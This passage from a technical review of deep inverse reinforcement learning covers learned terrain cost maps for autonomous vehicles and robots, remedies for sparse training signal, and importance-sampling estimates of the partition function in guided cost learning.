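| Hand-made | 0.441 | 0.284 | 78.13 |
| Standard network | 0.471 | 0.221 | 69.35 |
| Pooling network | 1.000 | 0.230 | 69.73 |
| Multi-scale network | 0.206 | 0.200 | 65.39 |

The multi-scale network was best on all three. Its NLL is 12.7 lower than the hand-made map's, so a typical driven path is about 340,000 times as probable under it. Over 60 steps, this is equivalent to making each step about 24% more probable. The NLL is somewhat unfair to the hand-made map, because engineers design such maps to find one good path, not to assign probabilities.

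The pooling network produced smoother costs than the standard one in sparsely measured areas, but it was slightly worse at predicting paths and failed the collision test. Its missed-path rate was 1.000, which means that at least one colliding path cost no more than the cheapest path anybody drove. The test is harsh because a single badly scored collision can decide the result. Wulfmeier, Wang and Posner found it easy to get false positives below 5%, but eliminating the last few raised the missed-path rate. The standard network had a milder form of this problem, missing slightly more of the drivers' paths than the hand-made map did even though it predicted them much better.

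### A scanner tilted by one degree

A hand-made map depends on accurate calibration. If the right-hand scanner points one degree higher or lower than the software assumes, its points ten metres away are off by about 17 cm, while the other scanner's points are correct. A flat cell with equal numbers of points from each scanner then has the same height variance as a cell with a 17 cm kerb running through it. The error grows with distance, so the map shows a wall in front of the cart where there is only tarmac.

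With this error in the data, the hand-made map missed 97.1% of the driven paths and the multi-scale network missed 52.5%. The network's MHD was 0.267, slightly better than the hand-made map's 0.284 with correct calibration. The network can tolerate the error because drivers kept crossing the false obstacles, so training lowered the cost of those obstacles, and real walls still looked different in the three input channels.

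But 0.525 is far worse than the 0.206 the network reached with good calibration, and worse than the 0.441 the hand-made map reached with it. The error was also constant and present in the training data, so the experiment supports using demonstrations to compensate for a fixed fault in a particular vehicle. It doesn't show that the network could handle a scanner knocked out of line after training, because the network would have seen no such examples.

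### Vehicle motion as an input

The Milton Keynes planner received the start and end of each path, but someone forecasting another vehicle's route does not know its destination. The terrain alone may not give enough information, since a car that approaches a fork at high speed will probably go straight on, while a slow one may turn. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Integrating kinematics and environment context into deep inverse reinforcement learning*, recorded about 30 km of off-road driving in an all-terrain vehicle, with over 1,000 trajectories of 20 to 40 m.

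Zhang and colleagues kept only position in the state and gave the vehicle's recent motion to the reward network. Adding speed to the state would make exact planning slow, because a 100×100 grid with ten possible speeds in each of two directions has a million states. The first stage of their network processes the maximum height, height variance and average colour of each cell. Colour helps because a rough patch that is light green is probably tall grass, which the vehicle can drive over. This stage uses dilated convolutions, whose filters skip cells and so cover a wide area without pooling. The second stage receives 25 feature maps from the first, two maps that give each cell's position relative to the vehicle, and three that describe the last five seconds of driving: the velocity in two directions and the curvature of the path. Each motion map has the same value in every cell.

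Zhang and colleagues divided the NLL by the length of the path, so it converts to a typical probability per step:

| | NLL per step | Typical probability of the driver's move | Hausdorff distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random policy | 1.35 | 0.26 | 25.62 |
| Deep IRL without motion | 1.33 | 0.26 | 25.46 |
| Behaviour cloning with motion | 0.87 | 0.42 | 10.54 |
| Deep IRL with motion | 0.69 | 0.50 | 6.71 |

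Without the motion maps, deep IRL was hardly better than chance. Behaviour cloning, which learns the driver's moves directly by supervised learning, did much better once it had the motion as an input, and IRL with the same input did better still. In this task, the input mattered more than the choice between the two methods. A Kalman filter, which extrapolates the vehicle's motion and ignores the terrain, reached a Hausdorff distance of 9.12, partly because many of the paths were nearly straight.

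When Zhang and colleagues replaced the laser features with a constant, the network still used the motion input to predict a cone of likely positions ahead of the vehicle. So a cell in front of a fast car gets a high reward partly because the car is about to drive through it, regardless of whether the driver prefers that ground. This helps with forecasting, but a planner that used the same map to reach a destination behind the car would be biased against turning around.

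Other papers still adopted the design. *Off-road Autonomous Vehicles Traversability Analysis and Trajectory Planning* (2019) also uses the vehicle's motion, and computes the planning sweeps and visitation frequencies efficiently with convolutions. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (Vijayakumar, Atmanand and Somayajula, 2024) adapts the two-stage network to dock a simulated boat, with a path-planning program as the demonstrator.

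### Reward maps for forecasting paths

Zhang and colleagues ran their planner without a fixed goal. Deo and Trivedi (2020), in *Trajectory Forecasts in Unknown Environments Conditioned on Grid-Based Plans*, made the network predict the goals as well. The network takes a bird's-eye image of the scene as input, and its first layers come from a network pretrained on ordinary photographs. It then takes in the speed and position maps and outputs two reward maps on a 25×25 grid. The path reward $r_p$ applies whenever the agent passes through a cell, and the goal reward $r_g$ applies once, if the agent stops there.

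Planning needs only a small change. Besides moving up, down, left or right, the agent can choose "end", which takes it to the goal state of its current cell. Soft value iteration keeps the value of each goal state fixed at $r_g$, whereas the older method fixed the value of one known goal at zero. A single policy then spreads its probability over several plausible destinations, such as the exits of a junction. Since a grid path has no timing, a second network uses the agent's recent motion to turn each sampled path into positions at specific moments.

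On nuScenes, a set of recordings from city traffic in Boston and Singapore, the system had the best published scores on most measures in April 2021. Only 3% of its predicted points fell off the road, against 7% or more for its competitors. Most of this improvement came from the grid paths. When Deo and Trivedi removed the grid and let the second network attend to the whole scene, the off-road rate rose to 10%. When they kept the grid but replaced IRL with behaviour cloning, the rate was 4%, and the average error of the closest of five forecasts rose from 1.45 m to 1.47 m. The learned reward therefore added little on these measures, but it did help the predicted paths follow the lane direction. The measure of deviation from that direction was 0.04 with IRL and 0.07 with cloning.

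An image of a map loses detail, such as which lane leads into which, so *GoIRL* (Pei, Shi and colleagues, 2025) processes the lanes as a graph and copies the resulting features into the corresponding grid cells. The reward network and the planner work on the grid as before. The system set new best scores on nuScenes and Argoverse, another driving benchmark, and handled changes to the drivable area better than supervised forecasters did. In the paper's example, a temporary barrier blocks the way ahead at a T-junction. A supervised model may keep predicting that cars drive straight on, as they did in the training data, whereas a planner can find another route on a reward map that reflects the barrier.

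Kathuria, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Implicit Social Navigation Behavior using Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, added moving people to the cost map, which the Milton Keynes system had left out. A simulated robot meets a person at a narrow doorway, and its network receives a top-down image, the past paths of both, the person's speed and heading, and the robot's goal. The reward map changes as the person moves. Kathuria and colleagues also gave the robot a "stay" action and marked the places where the expert had stopped for more than three seconds, to keep the waiting that earlier methods deleted. The robot learned to yield from only 15 expert recordings.

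### Pretrained features and filled-in maps

The largest change since 2023 is in the input to the reward network. In Zhang, Sikchi and colleagues' *CRESTE* (2025), the reward network is a multi-scale network of the Milton Keynes type with 0.5 million parameters. Its input comes from an encoder of 25.5 million parameters, trained to imitate two large vision models, DINOv2 and Segment Anything 2. The encoder turns a camera image and laser depths into a map of features and fills in areas that objects hide from the sensors. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the reward network trains on three hours of demonstrations.

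The CRESTE team tested a wheeled robot on routes of about 100 m at five urban sites, two of which were in the training data. They removed the map-filling part of the encoder, the use of alternative paths that a person had marked as bad, or both. Averaged over the five sites, the number of times a person had to intervene per 100 m was:

| | Demonstrations only | Demonstrations and bad paths |
|---|---|---|
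| Without map filling | 10.9 | 4.2 |
| With map filling | 7.4 | 1.8 |

A method that relied only on obstacles' shape to avoid them needed 10.8 interventions, so IRL without the filled-in map was no better than ordinary obstacle avoidance. Each method drove each route only twice, but the differences are large. On a longer, 1.9 km route, the full system needed one intervention.

*Learning Risk-Aware Costmaps via Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Off-Road Navigation* (Triest, Guaman Castro and colleagues, 2023) trained cost networks that also estimate their own uncertainty. The networks reproduced expert paths 44% better than a cost map based on terrain shape, and needed 57% fewer interventions. *TravSUITE* (Triest, Shaban and colleagues, 2026), a later off-road system, collects laser and camera features in a three-dimensional map as the vehicle drives. A large network then predicts a cost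 and a safe speed for each cell. During training, the network also predicts what the map will look like once the vehicle has driven past and measured everything from close up, using targets that need no human labels. *Inverse reinforcement learning for autonomous navigation via differentiable semantic mapping and planning* (2021) also trains the map-building step.

Triest and colleagues had about four hours of expert driving data from two sites, and trained several versions on roughly 60% of the data from the main site. The table gives each version's MHD to the expert's path on the remaining data from the main site and on the data from the second site.

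| Version | Main site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| Large network, demonstrations only | 1.774 | 1.540 |
| Small convolutional network, demonstrations only | 1.525 | 1.496 |
| Hand-designed cost formula on the filled-in map | 1.455 | 1.397 |
| Large network, demonstrations and map filling | 1.394 | 1.399 |
| Small convolutional network on the filled-in map | 1.304 | 1.385 |

The large network did worst when it learned only from the demonstrations, and among the best when it also learned to fill in the map. The hand-designed formula, whose coefficients the group tuned with IRL, matched the large network at the second site. A better description of the terrain seems to help more than a more flexible cost function, much as in the Google Maps comparison of neural and linear rewards.

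In a trial on a snowy 1.4 km course, the small network without map filling needed four interventions. It once gave a low cost to vegetation outside the camera's view, and the vehicle drove into a dead end. The large network with map filling needed two interventions, and the hand-designed formula needed one. The large network predicts a probability distribution over costs for each cell, and a fourth version used this to plan with the average of the worst outcomes when the vehicle was moving fast. It also needed one intervention and was the only version without a collision. Each count comes from a single run, so the trial is weak evidence for ranking the better versions.

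### Cost maps for different drivers

The Milton Keynes network learned one cost map from 13 drivers, which averages out their differences. Meng, Wang and colleagues (2026) wanted to preserve such differences in *PATH*. Fifteen people steered a small vehicle by remote control over a hillside, choosing between a steep direct route and a longer, gentler one. The researchers used a questionnaire to classify them as aggressive, neutral or conservative. The network combines camera and laser features with three seconds of the vehicle's speed, turning rate, roll and pitch. It copies these motion readings into every cell, as Zhang and colleagues did in 2018.

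The network has five output heads, each of which predicts a cost map and a speed map. A fixed rule then combines these maps cell by cell according to the operator's type, which the network never receives. For a conservative operator, the rule takes the highest of the five costs and the lowest of the five speeds. For an aggressive one, it takes the average cost and the highest speed.

On paths from people outside the training data, the matching setting had an MHD from the driven path of 0.17 m (aggressive) and 0.15 m (conservative), compared with 0.37 m and 0.36 m for the best single-map baseline. The wrong setting raised the distances to about 0.6 m, which was worse than ignoring preferences. However, the test group had only one operator of each type, so the close fit may partly reflect how those particular people drive.

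## Terrain that no demonstration covers: the sparse training signal and its remedies

The error that trains a reward network is the number of visits the demonstrators made to a cell minus the number the model expects. It is zero in any cell that neither the demonstrators nor the planner visit. A cost network therefore gets feedback only along the driven path and in the area the planner explores around it, whereas an image segmentation network, which labels every pixel of a photograph, gets feedback at every pixel. On the Milton Keynes grid, a 15 m path covers about 60 of 10,000 cells, or 0.6%. Larger maps make the signal sparser. TravSUITE trains on 50 m paths in maps of 62,500 cells, so each path covers about 0.2% of the cells.

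Under the MaxEnt model, every reachable cell has a nonzero expected visit count. But a route whose total reward is 10 lower than the best route's is about 22,000 times less likely, so over most of the map the expected visits are too few to train the reward network.

The feedback also fades once the planner behaves well. Suppose the planner cuts through a hedge that the drivers went around. Training raises the cost of the hedge until the planner goes around it too, and then the error disappears. The hedge's cost ends up just high enough to justify that detour. If avoiding the hedge on a later trip takes a much longer detour, the planner may drive through it.

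### What goes wrong away from the paths

The costs of cells that receive no error signal still change during training, because all cells share the network's weights. These costs depend on what the network learned from other cells, and nothing corrects them. In *Incorporating Human Domain Knowledge into Large Scale Cost Function Learning*, Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner (2016) attribute the noisy patches and artificial obstacles in learned cost maps to this problem. Laser points become sparser with distance, which makes it worse.

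Another symptom, visible in the maps of *Watch This*, is that high cost spreads beyond the edges of obstacles. Drivers leave room between the cart and a wall, so they visit the good ground beside the wall no more than the wall itself. Training raises the cost of either area when the planner enters it, and the demonstrations give the network little evidence of where the wall begins.

All of Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner's learned maps also show false obstacles starting about 13 m ahead of the vehicle, which is the length of the demonstrated paths. The planner sometimes explores ground at that distance but the demonstrations never reach it, so the training error there always raises the cost. The length of the demonstrations limits how far ahead the map is usable. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner treat this limit as a design choice about how far to trust the sensors.

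### Pretraining on a hand-made map

Their remedy is to pretrain the network on a dense signal. A program computes a hand-designed cost map from each laser scan, without human labelling, and the network learns to reproduce it. This produces an error in every cell, including those far from any path. Ordinary IRL then refines the same network on the demonstrations. The refinement needs fewer iterations than training from random weights, so they stopped it early to avoid overfitting.

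They tested this on the Milton Keynes recordings with the multi-scale network, again measuring negative log-likelihood (NLL) and modified Hausdorff distance (MHD):

| Cost map | NLL | MHD |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made | 56.402 | 0.286 |
| Network without pretraining | 47.535 | 0.218 |
| Network with pretraining | 46.767 | 0.182 |

Pretraining made a typical driven path about twice as probable and brought the model's paths 17% closer to it. Most of the improvement in NLL over the hand-made map came from the demonstrations alone, as expected, since the test paths run through the kind of ground the demonstrations cover.

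The benefit for unvisited ground is clearer in a test with collisions. Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner used each map to classify a mix of real drives and artificial paths that hit obstacles as passable or blocked. Precision is the share of paths accepted as passable that really are, and recall is the share of passable paths that the map accepts. The hand-made map had high precision but low recall, so it was safe but often left the cart stuck. Pretraining clearly raised the network's precision, bringing it close to that of the hand-made map, and the network's recall was far higher than the hand-made map's.

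The hand-made map's limit on height differences within a cell fails in a few typical places:

- A steep ramp can exceed the limit although the cart could drive up it.
- In an underpass, the laser hits both floor and ceiling, so the open passage looks like a wall.
- The individual steps of a staircase can stay under the limit, so the map shows stairs as passable.

In examples from Wulfmeier, Rao and Posner, the pretrained and refined network treats slopes as passable and stairs as obstacles, although the hand-made map it started from did the reverse. Training can correct such mistakes when the planner's routes differ from the drivers'. If the map gives stairs a low cost, the planner plans routes up them where no driver went, and training raises their cost. Training lowers the cost of wrongly blocked ramps because drivers use them. But if the map wrongly blocks a place that the drivers never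 needed, neither the planner nor the drivers go there, so training has no error to correct and the mistake can survive.

### Examples of bad paths

The network can also learn about terrain that no demonstration covers from examples of paths that nobody should take. *Watch This* suggested training on collisions, and CRESTE, the city navigation system from the previous section, developed a full procedure for training on bad paths.

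Zhang and colleagues first train the reward network on demonstrations alone and use it to plan paths. Where a plan differs from the expert's path, a program creates several alternatives by picking a few points along the expert's path, shifting them at random, and planning a drivable route through them from the same start to the same goal. A person looks at the camera image and marks the alternatives that a robot should not take, which the paper calls counterfactuals. The network then trains again on both the demonstrations and the counterfactuals, and the cycle can repeat.

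The error for a cell becomes

$$\rho^E - \big(\alpha\,\rho^S + (1-\alpha)\,\rho^\pi\big),$$

where $\rho^E$, $\rho^S$ and $\rho^\pi$ are the visit frequencies of the expert, the marked bad paths and the current policy, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the influence of the bad paths. With $\alpha = 0$ this is the usual error map. If a bad path crosses a flower bed that neither the expert nor the planner ever touched, the error there is $-\alpha\rho^S$ instead of zero, and the reward of the flower bed goes down.

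The formula follows from the assumption that the expert's total reward should be higher than both the policy's and that of the bad paths, and so higher than that of any mixture of the two. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a probability with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for noisy comparisons in which the better option wins more often as the gap in reward grows. In theory, training should use the mixture that is hardest for the expert to beat in each scene, but in practice they fix $\alpha$ and maximise the gap in reward directly.

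In CRESTE's road tests, training with the bad paths reduced interventions even in places absent from the training data. In one unseen park, the robot needed 8.6 interventions per 100 m without the bad paths and none with them, though over only two runs. The method needs no extra driving, but a person has to spend time marking paths on old recordings. Because the alternatives are distorted copies of the expert's path, they mostly add feedback near it and not at the far edges of the map.

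### Uncertainty and risk

When cost estimates for unvisited ground are unreliable, the planner can at least avoid relying on them. In 2023, Triest and colleagues trained 16 cost networks on about an hour of off-road driving. Each training step picks one network at random, plans under its cost map and updates only that network. The networks tend to agree on terrain that the demonstrations cover, but little constrains their predictions elsewhere, so the spread of those predictions measures uncertainty.

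Triest and colleagues combine the 16 networks' cost predictions for each cell using conditional value-at-risk (CVaR), which averages only the worst part of the predictions. Suppose all 16 networks predict a cost of 3 for one cell, while for another cell twelve predict 1 and four predict 9. Both cells average 3, but the worst quarter of predictions averages 3 for the first cell and 9 for the second, so a cautious planner avoids the second. Averaging the best quarter instead gives 3 and 1, which suits a vehicle that should take risks.

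Cautious settings sent the vehicle around grass about 25 cm high, and bold ones took it through taller patches. On a 1.6 km course, the cautious and bold settings each needed four interventions, the plain average needed three, and a map that treated tall objects as obstacles needed seven. The improvement over that map therefore came from the learned costs, with no sign that adjusting for risk added to it. Triest and colleagues leave the choice of risk level as an open problem.

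Paths planned with sixteen linear cost functions matched the expert's almost as closely as those from the best networks, with an MHD of 1.847 against 1.794, but the linear cost maps hardly changed with the risk setting. The linear functions apparently agreed with each other even on rare terrain, so they gave little warning there.

In TravSUITE, where a single network predicts the spread of costs, Triest and colleagues tie caution to speed. They also reduce caution when the vehicle is barely moving, so that it doesn't get stuck behind every doubtful patch. The clearest test used traffic cones, which did not occur in the training data. Without the risk adjustment, the planner's path ran straight through the cones, and a hand-designed cost formula barely distinguished them from the tall plants beside the trail. With the adjustment, the vehicle drove around the cones through the grass. The adjustment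 lowered its average speed from 4.79 to 4.49 m/s.

This is one kind of object on one course, and a network can be confidently wrong about something unfamiliar. Triest and colleagues call their uncertainty estimate rudimentary.

### Features from pretrained vision models

Large vision models are trained on images of far more kinds of ground than any set of driving recordings contains. If the input represents wet grass as similar to dry grass and different from tarmac, a reward network trained on one kind of grass should give a sensible cost to the other. This is the reasoning behind CRESTE's encoder.

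Pretrained features alone do not replace the missing signal, though. Every version of the large TravSUITE network received features from a pretrained vision model as input, and all of them trained on the same demonstrations. The versions differed in which parts of the filled-in map, if any, they also learned to predict. These predictions give an error in every cell that the vehicle passed within 10 m of at some point in the recording, whether or not it drove there. The table gives the MHD to the expert's path at the two test sites:

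| Extra prediction task | Main site | Second site |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.774 | 1.540 |
| Vision-model features | 1.540 | 1.462 |
| Scores for terrain classes | 1.488 | 1.423 |
| Shape of the terrain | 1.414 | 1.441 |
| All three | 1.394 | 1.399 |

Every task helped at both sites. Predicting the terrain's shape, which needs no pretrained model, helped most at the main site. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an error in many more cells, whatever its source.

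How a system takes in the features also seems to matter little. Zhang and colleagues compared a camera-only robot that used the vision model DINOv2 directly with one whose encoder had learned to imitate it. Over five runs at one site, the first needed 1.69 interventions per 100 m and the second 1.38, a difference well within the variation between runs. Adding laser depth to the second robot lowered its rate to 0.76.

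### Whether a hand-made prior defeats the purpose

Pretraining requires engineers to write a cost function, which IRL was supposed to make unnecessary. *Spatiotemporal Costmap Inference for MPC via Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which learns costs for highway driving, raises this objection and replaces pretraining with a "zeroing" loss that gives unvisited states a high cost.

But that is also a prior, and a strong one. It works on a highway, where the ground beside the lanes is off limits. In open country, most of the drivable ground has no tracks on it. For *Learning Traversability for Long Horizon Off-Road Navigation*, Viswanath, Gregory and colleagues (2026) collected 1,130 km of GPS tracks over 1,244 km² of terrain. Even if each track covered a strip 3 m wide, together they would cover about 0.3% of the area.

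Viswanath and colleagues train without a planner, so their method is not IRL, but they face the same problem and treat unvisited ground as unknown. Their loss first counts all unvisited cells as bad. It then uses the cells with tracks and the expected share of good cells to estimate how much of that loss comes from good cells without tracks, and subtracts that amount.

They also add three hand-made priors to the loss, each with at most 4% of the weight of the main loss. These favour gentle slopes, ground without sudden drops, and surfaces that reflect the laser strongly, as trails do and water does not. To test the priors, Viswanath and colleagues took 73 pairs of routes, each pair joining the same endpoints, with many tracks on one route and few on the other. They then compared the average scores, from 0 to 1, that the network gave each route. With only tracks and mapped roads as targets,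 the gap was 0.035, probably because a network can satisfy such targets by giving almost everything a high score. With only the three priors it was 0.124, and with both it was 0.200.

A fully hand-designed map took more work and did slightly worse. Viswanath and colleagues tuned its weights separately for each site, but its planned routes were still 68.4 m from the driven ones on average, compared with 61.3 m for the learned map. The best weights varied so much that no single set worked at every site, whereas the learned map used the same weights for all of them.

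This suggests that the objection holds for complete cost maps but is much weaker against rough priors. A rule such as "steep ground is probably bad" takes little engineering, and demonstrations can correct it wherever people drive. Where nobody drives, the engineer's rule largely decides the cost, because the demonstrations contain no information about those places. The other remedies also depend on human input, either from a person who marks bad paths or from an engineer who chooses a risk level.

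Pretraining on a hand-made cost map can do harm if the map's errors are widespread. For example, a network pretrained on the Milton Keynes map with the tilted scanner would begin by learning false walls. Wulfmeier and colleagues proposed keeping the hand-made map and training a network only on the difference between it and the cost that best explains the drivers' behaviour.

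## Estimating the partition function from sampled trajectories

Exact planning needs a small set of states and a transition model, and a robot arm often has neither. Its states are continuous, so $Z$ is an integral over infinitely many trajectories, and its transition model may be unknown because, for example, nobody has measured the weight and friction of the cup it is handling. Several methods instead estimate $Z$ from trajectories recorded as the robot moves.

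Written with costs, as in most of this work, the MaxEnt model is $p(\tau) = \frac{1}{Z}e^{-c(\tau)}$ with $Z = \int e^{-c(\tau)}\,d\tau$.

### The sampled loss and its gradient

Suppose a sampling policy generates trajectories with a known probability density $q(\tau)$. Multiplying and dividing by $q$ turns the integral into an average over those trajectories:

$$Z = \int \frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\, q(\tau)\, d\tau = \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\frac{e^{-c(\tau)}}{q(\tau)}\right] \approx \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j, \qquad w_j = \frac{e^{-c(\tau_j)}}{q(\tau_j)}.$$

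This is importance sampling, and $w_j$ is the importance weight of sample $j$. Dividing by $q$ corrects for the policy producing some trajectories more often than others.

Earlier sampling methods used costs that were linear in hand-made features. Finn, Levine and Abbeel (2016), in *Guided Cost Learning*, put the estimate into the MaxEnt loss for any cost function $c_\theta$, including a neural network. With $N$ demonstrations and $M$ samples, the loss is

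$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c_\theta(\tau_i) + \log \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j.$$

The derivative of $w_j$ is $-w_j$ times the derivative of the cost, so the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} \nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_i) - \sum_{j} \frac{w_j}{\sum_k w_k}\, \nabla_\theta c_\theta(\tau_j).$$

The normalised weights $w_j / \sum_k w_k$ sum to one and estimate how probable each sampled trajectory is under the current cost. They replace the expected visits that the planner computes in Deep MaxEnt. A gradient step lowers the cost along the demonstrations and raises it along the samples, especially those with large weights.

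The importance weights can be computed without a transition model, even though $q(\tau)$ depends on how the world responds to each action. *Relative Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Boularias, Kober and Peters, 2011) showed that the unknown transition probabilities cancel. Its model multiplies $e^{-c(\tau)}$ by the transition probabilities along the trajectory, as the 2008 MaxEnt paper did, and $q(\tau)$ contains the same factors. After they cancel, the only probabilities left are those of the robot's own actions, which are available from its control program. The drawback is that the model keeps the 2008 paper's approximation for actions with uncertain outcomes, which can overvalue risky actions.

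### Samples that miss the cheap trajectories

Suppose there are only three possible trajectories, with costs of 0, 1 and 3. Then $Z = 1 + 0.368 + 0.050 = 1.418$. The table compares a sampling policy that mostly produces the trajectory with cost 3 with one that samples in proportion to $e^{-c}$.

| Cost | $e^{-c}$ | Poor $q$ | Weight | Ideal $q$ | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.05 | 20.0 | 0.705 | 1.418 |
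| 1 | 0.368 | 0.05 | 7.36 | 0.259 | 1.418 |
| 3 | 0.050 | 0.90 | 0.055 | 0.035 | 1.418 |

The estimate is correct on average for any $q$ that gives every trajectory a positive probability, as the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes, but a single batch can be far off. With the poor policy, ten samples miss both low-cost trajectories 35% of the time ($0.9^{10}$), and the estimate is then 0.055, about 26 times too small. If the lowest-cost trajectory appears once, it adds 2 to the estimate, which is more than $Z$ itself. The standard deviation of a ten-sample estimate is 1.44, and reducing it to a tenth of $Z$ would take about 1,000 samples.

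The gradient estimate can also be wrong. Suppose the demonstrators choose among the three trajectories exactly as the model predicts, so the costs are already right and the true gradient is zero. If a batch contains only the highest-cost trajectory, that trajectory gets a normalised weight of 1 instead of 0.035, and the update raises its cost further and lowers the costs of the other two.

With the ideal sampling policy, every weight equals $Z$, so one sample gives $Z$ exactly. But this policy depends on the cost function, which training is meant to find. The central idea of guided cost learning (Finn et al.) is therefore to retrain the sampling policy as the cost changes.

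### Why the loss can fall without limit

An underestimate of $Z$ also lets the network reduce the loss without learning a better cost function. Suppose that all demonstrations follow the lowest-cost trajectory and that the ten samples contain only the high-cost one. The loss is $0 + \log 0.055 = -2.89$. Since the loss is minus the logarithm of the demonstration's probability, that probability would be 18, which is impossible. If the network lowers the cost of the demonstrated trajectory to −10 and changes nothing else, the first term of the loss drops by 10 and the sampled term stays the same. Lowering that cost further reduces the loss without limit.

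Lowering the cost of a demonstrated trajectory cannot reduce the true loss without limit, because $Z$ includes that trajectory and grows as its cost falls. But when $Z$ is estimated from samples in a continuous space, a sample practically never coincides with a demonstration, so a flexible network can often lower the demonstration's cost without affecting the costs of the samples. Finn and colleagues report that with small batches the loss frequently became unbounded.

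Their remedy is to add the demonstrations to the sample set. Let $z_i$ be one divided by the sampling density of demonstration $i$. If $N$ of the $M$ samples are the demonstrations, the sum inside the logarithm is at least as large as their part of it. The logarithm of an average is never less than the average of the logarithms, so

$$\log \frac{1}{M}\sum_j z_j e^{-c(\tau_j)} \;\ge\; \log\frac{N}{M} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\log z_i - c(\tau_i)\big).$$

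Adding the demonstrations' average cost to both sides cancels $c(\tau_i)$, so the loss is at least $\log\frac{N}{M} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_i \log z_i$ for any cost network.

In the example, let half of the sample set be demonstrations and half come from the poor policy. The demonstrated trajectory then has a density of $\frac12(1 + 0.05) = 0.525$ and the expensive one $\frac12 \times 0.9 = 0.45$. If $c_1$ is the cost of the demonstrated trajectory, the loss becomes

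$$c_1 + \log\big(0.952\,e^{-c_1} + 0.055\big).$$

At $c_1 = 0$ this is 0.008. At $c_1 = -10$ it is −0.049, which is also its limit as $c_1 \to -\infty$.

The same change makes the estimate of $Z$ more accurate. *A Connection Between Generative Adversarial Networks, Inverse Reinforcement Learning, and Energy-Based Models* (Finn, Christiano and colleagues, 2016) explains that training gives the demonstrations a low cost, so they are the trajectories that a poor sampling policy is most likely to miss. Here the estimate at $c_1 = 0$ rises from 0.055 to 1.008. The remaining error comes from the middle trajectory, which appears in neither the demonstrations nor the samples.

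One can also restrict the network's output. In *Recursive Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ghanem, Howell and colleagues (2025) start from the sampled loss but want to update the cost after each new observation, which the logarithm of a sum in that loss prevents. They assume that the cost and the sampling density both stay between fixed limits, for instance by ending the network in a sigmoid function, and minimise an upper bound on the loss that is a plain sum over the data. Limits on the cost would also bound the original loss from below, since the network could not lower a demonstration's cost indefinitely.

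### Densities for mixed samples

Running a real robot is slow, so guided cost learning keeps the trajectories from every earlier version of the sampling policy. Finn and her co-authors evaluate all of them under a fusion distribution, the average of the densities of the $k$ policies that produced them:

$$z_j = \Big[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{\kappa=1}^{k} q_\kappa(\tau_j)\Big]^{-1}.$$

The appendix of *Learning Deep Mean Field Games for Modeling Large Population Behavior* (2017) shows why dividing by the mixture density is valid. The derivation gives each policy a share of every trajectory, in proportion to the number of samples it contributed and its density at that trajectory. The shares add up to one, so the estimate of $Z$ remains correct on average. Each policy's own density then cancels, leaving the mixture density in the denominator. The plain average in the formula assumes that all policies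 contributed the same number of samples. Otherwise, each density needs a weight proportional to its policy's number of samples.

The fusion distribution can make the estimate much less variable. Suppose we draw five samples from the poor policy above and five from an improved one that produces the three trajectories with probabilities 0.70, 0.25 and 0.05. Dividing each sample by the density of its own policy gives the estimate a standard deviation of 1.02, while dividing by the density of the fusion distribution gives 0.21. When the poor policy produces the lowest-cost trajectory, that sample's weight falls from 20 to 2.67, because the improved policy often produces the same trajectory.

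The importance weights for the demonstrations also require a density, but nobody knows the distribution that generated them. Finn, Levine and Abbeel fit a single Gaussian over trajectories to all the demonstrations, which gives only a rough estimate. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle one metre to the left and half one metre to the right, each group with a spread of 10 cm. The fitted Gaussian is then centred on the obstacle. Its density where people actually went is up to about eight times too low, which makes the demonstrations' weights too large by the same factor. Finn, Christiano and colleagues suggest using the current cost model as the density estimate instead, which turns $\log Z$ into the bias of a classifier that separates demonstrations from samples.

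### Uniform samples and samples near the demonstrations

Before guided cost learning, the sampling distribution usually stayed fixed. Boularias and his colleagues used a uniform policy, which picks every action with equal probability, in two of their tests. In one, a grid of 2,500 cells where moves failed 30% of the time, their method found a reward similar to the true one from ten demonstrations and only ten sampled trajectories. A MaxEnt method that first estimated a transition model from samples missed the high reward at the goal because its model was inaccurate.

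The third test was ball-in-a-cup, a toy in which the player swings a ball on a string into a cup. From ten recorded human attempts and 1,000 sampled trajectories, the method learned a reward over 290 features that led to 100% success in simulation. The policy search started from slightly altered human movements, though, so the reward only had to guide corrections to motions that were already nearly right.

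Uniform sampling fails on longer and more precise tasks. If a task requires each of 100 successive actions to fall in the better half of its range, a uniform policy succeeds about once in $10^{30}$ attempts. *Learning Objective Functions for Manipulation* (Kalakrishnan et al., 2013) avoids this problem with path integral IRL, which samples trajectories close to each demonstration. The method assumes only that a demonstration is better than nearby trajectories, not that it is the best overall.

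Mainprice, Hayne and Berenson (2016), in *Goal Set Inverse Optimal Control and Iterative Re-planning*, used the method to predict how people reach for objects while working side by side. They represented a reach of about one second as 100 positions of a body model with 23 degrees of freedom, or 2,300 numbers. Random changes to these numbers would mostly produce jerky motions no person would make, so they sampled from a Gaussian distribution around each demonstration that favours deviations with low acceleration, and discarded samples that collided with something.

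This approach provides no information about trajectories far from the demonstrations. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) notes that path integral methods leave out trajectories that depart from the demonstration and need much more control effort. The learned cost could therefore be low for a completely different movement, and no sample would reveal it. Aghasadeghi and Bretl (2011), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State Spaces with Path Integrals*, partly addressed this by repeatedly adding the best trajectory under the current cost to their 50 samples.

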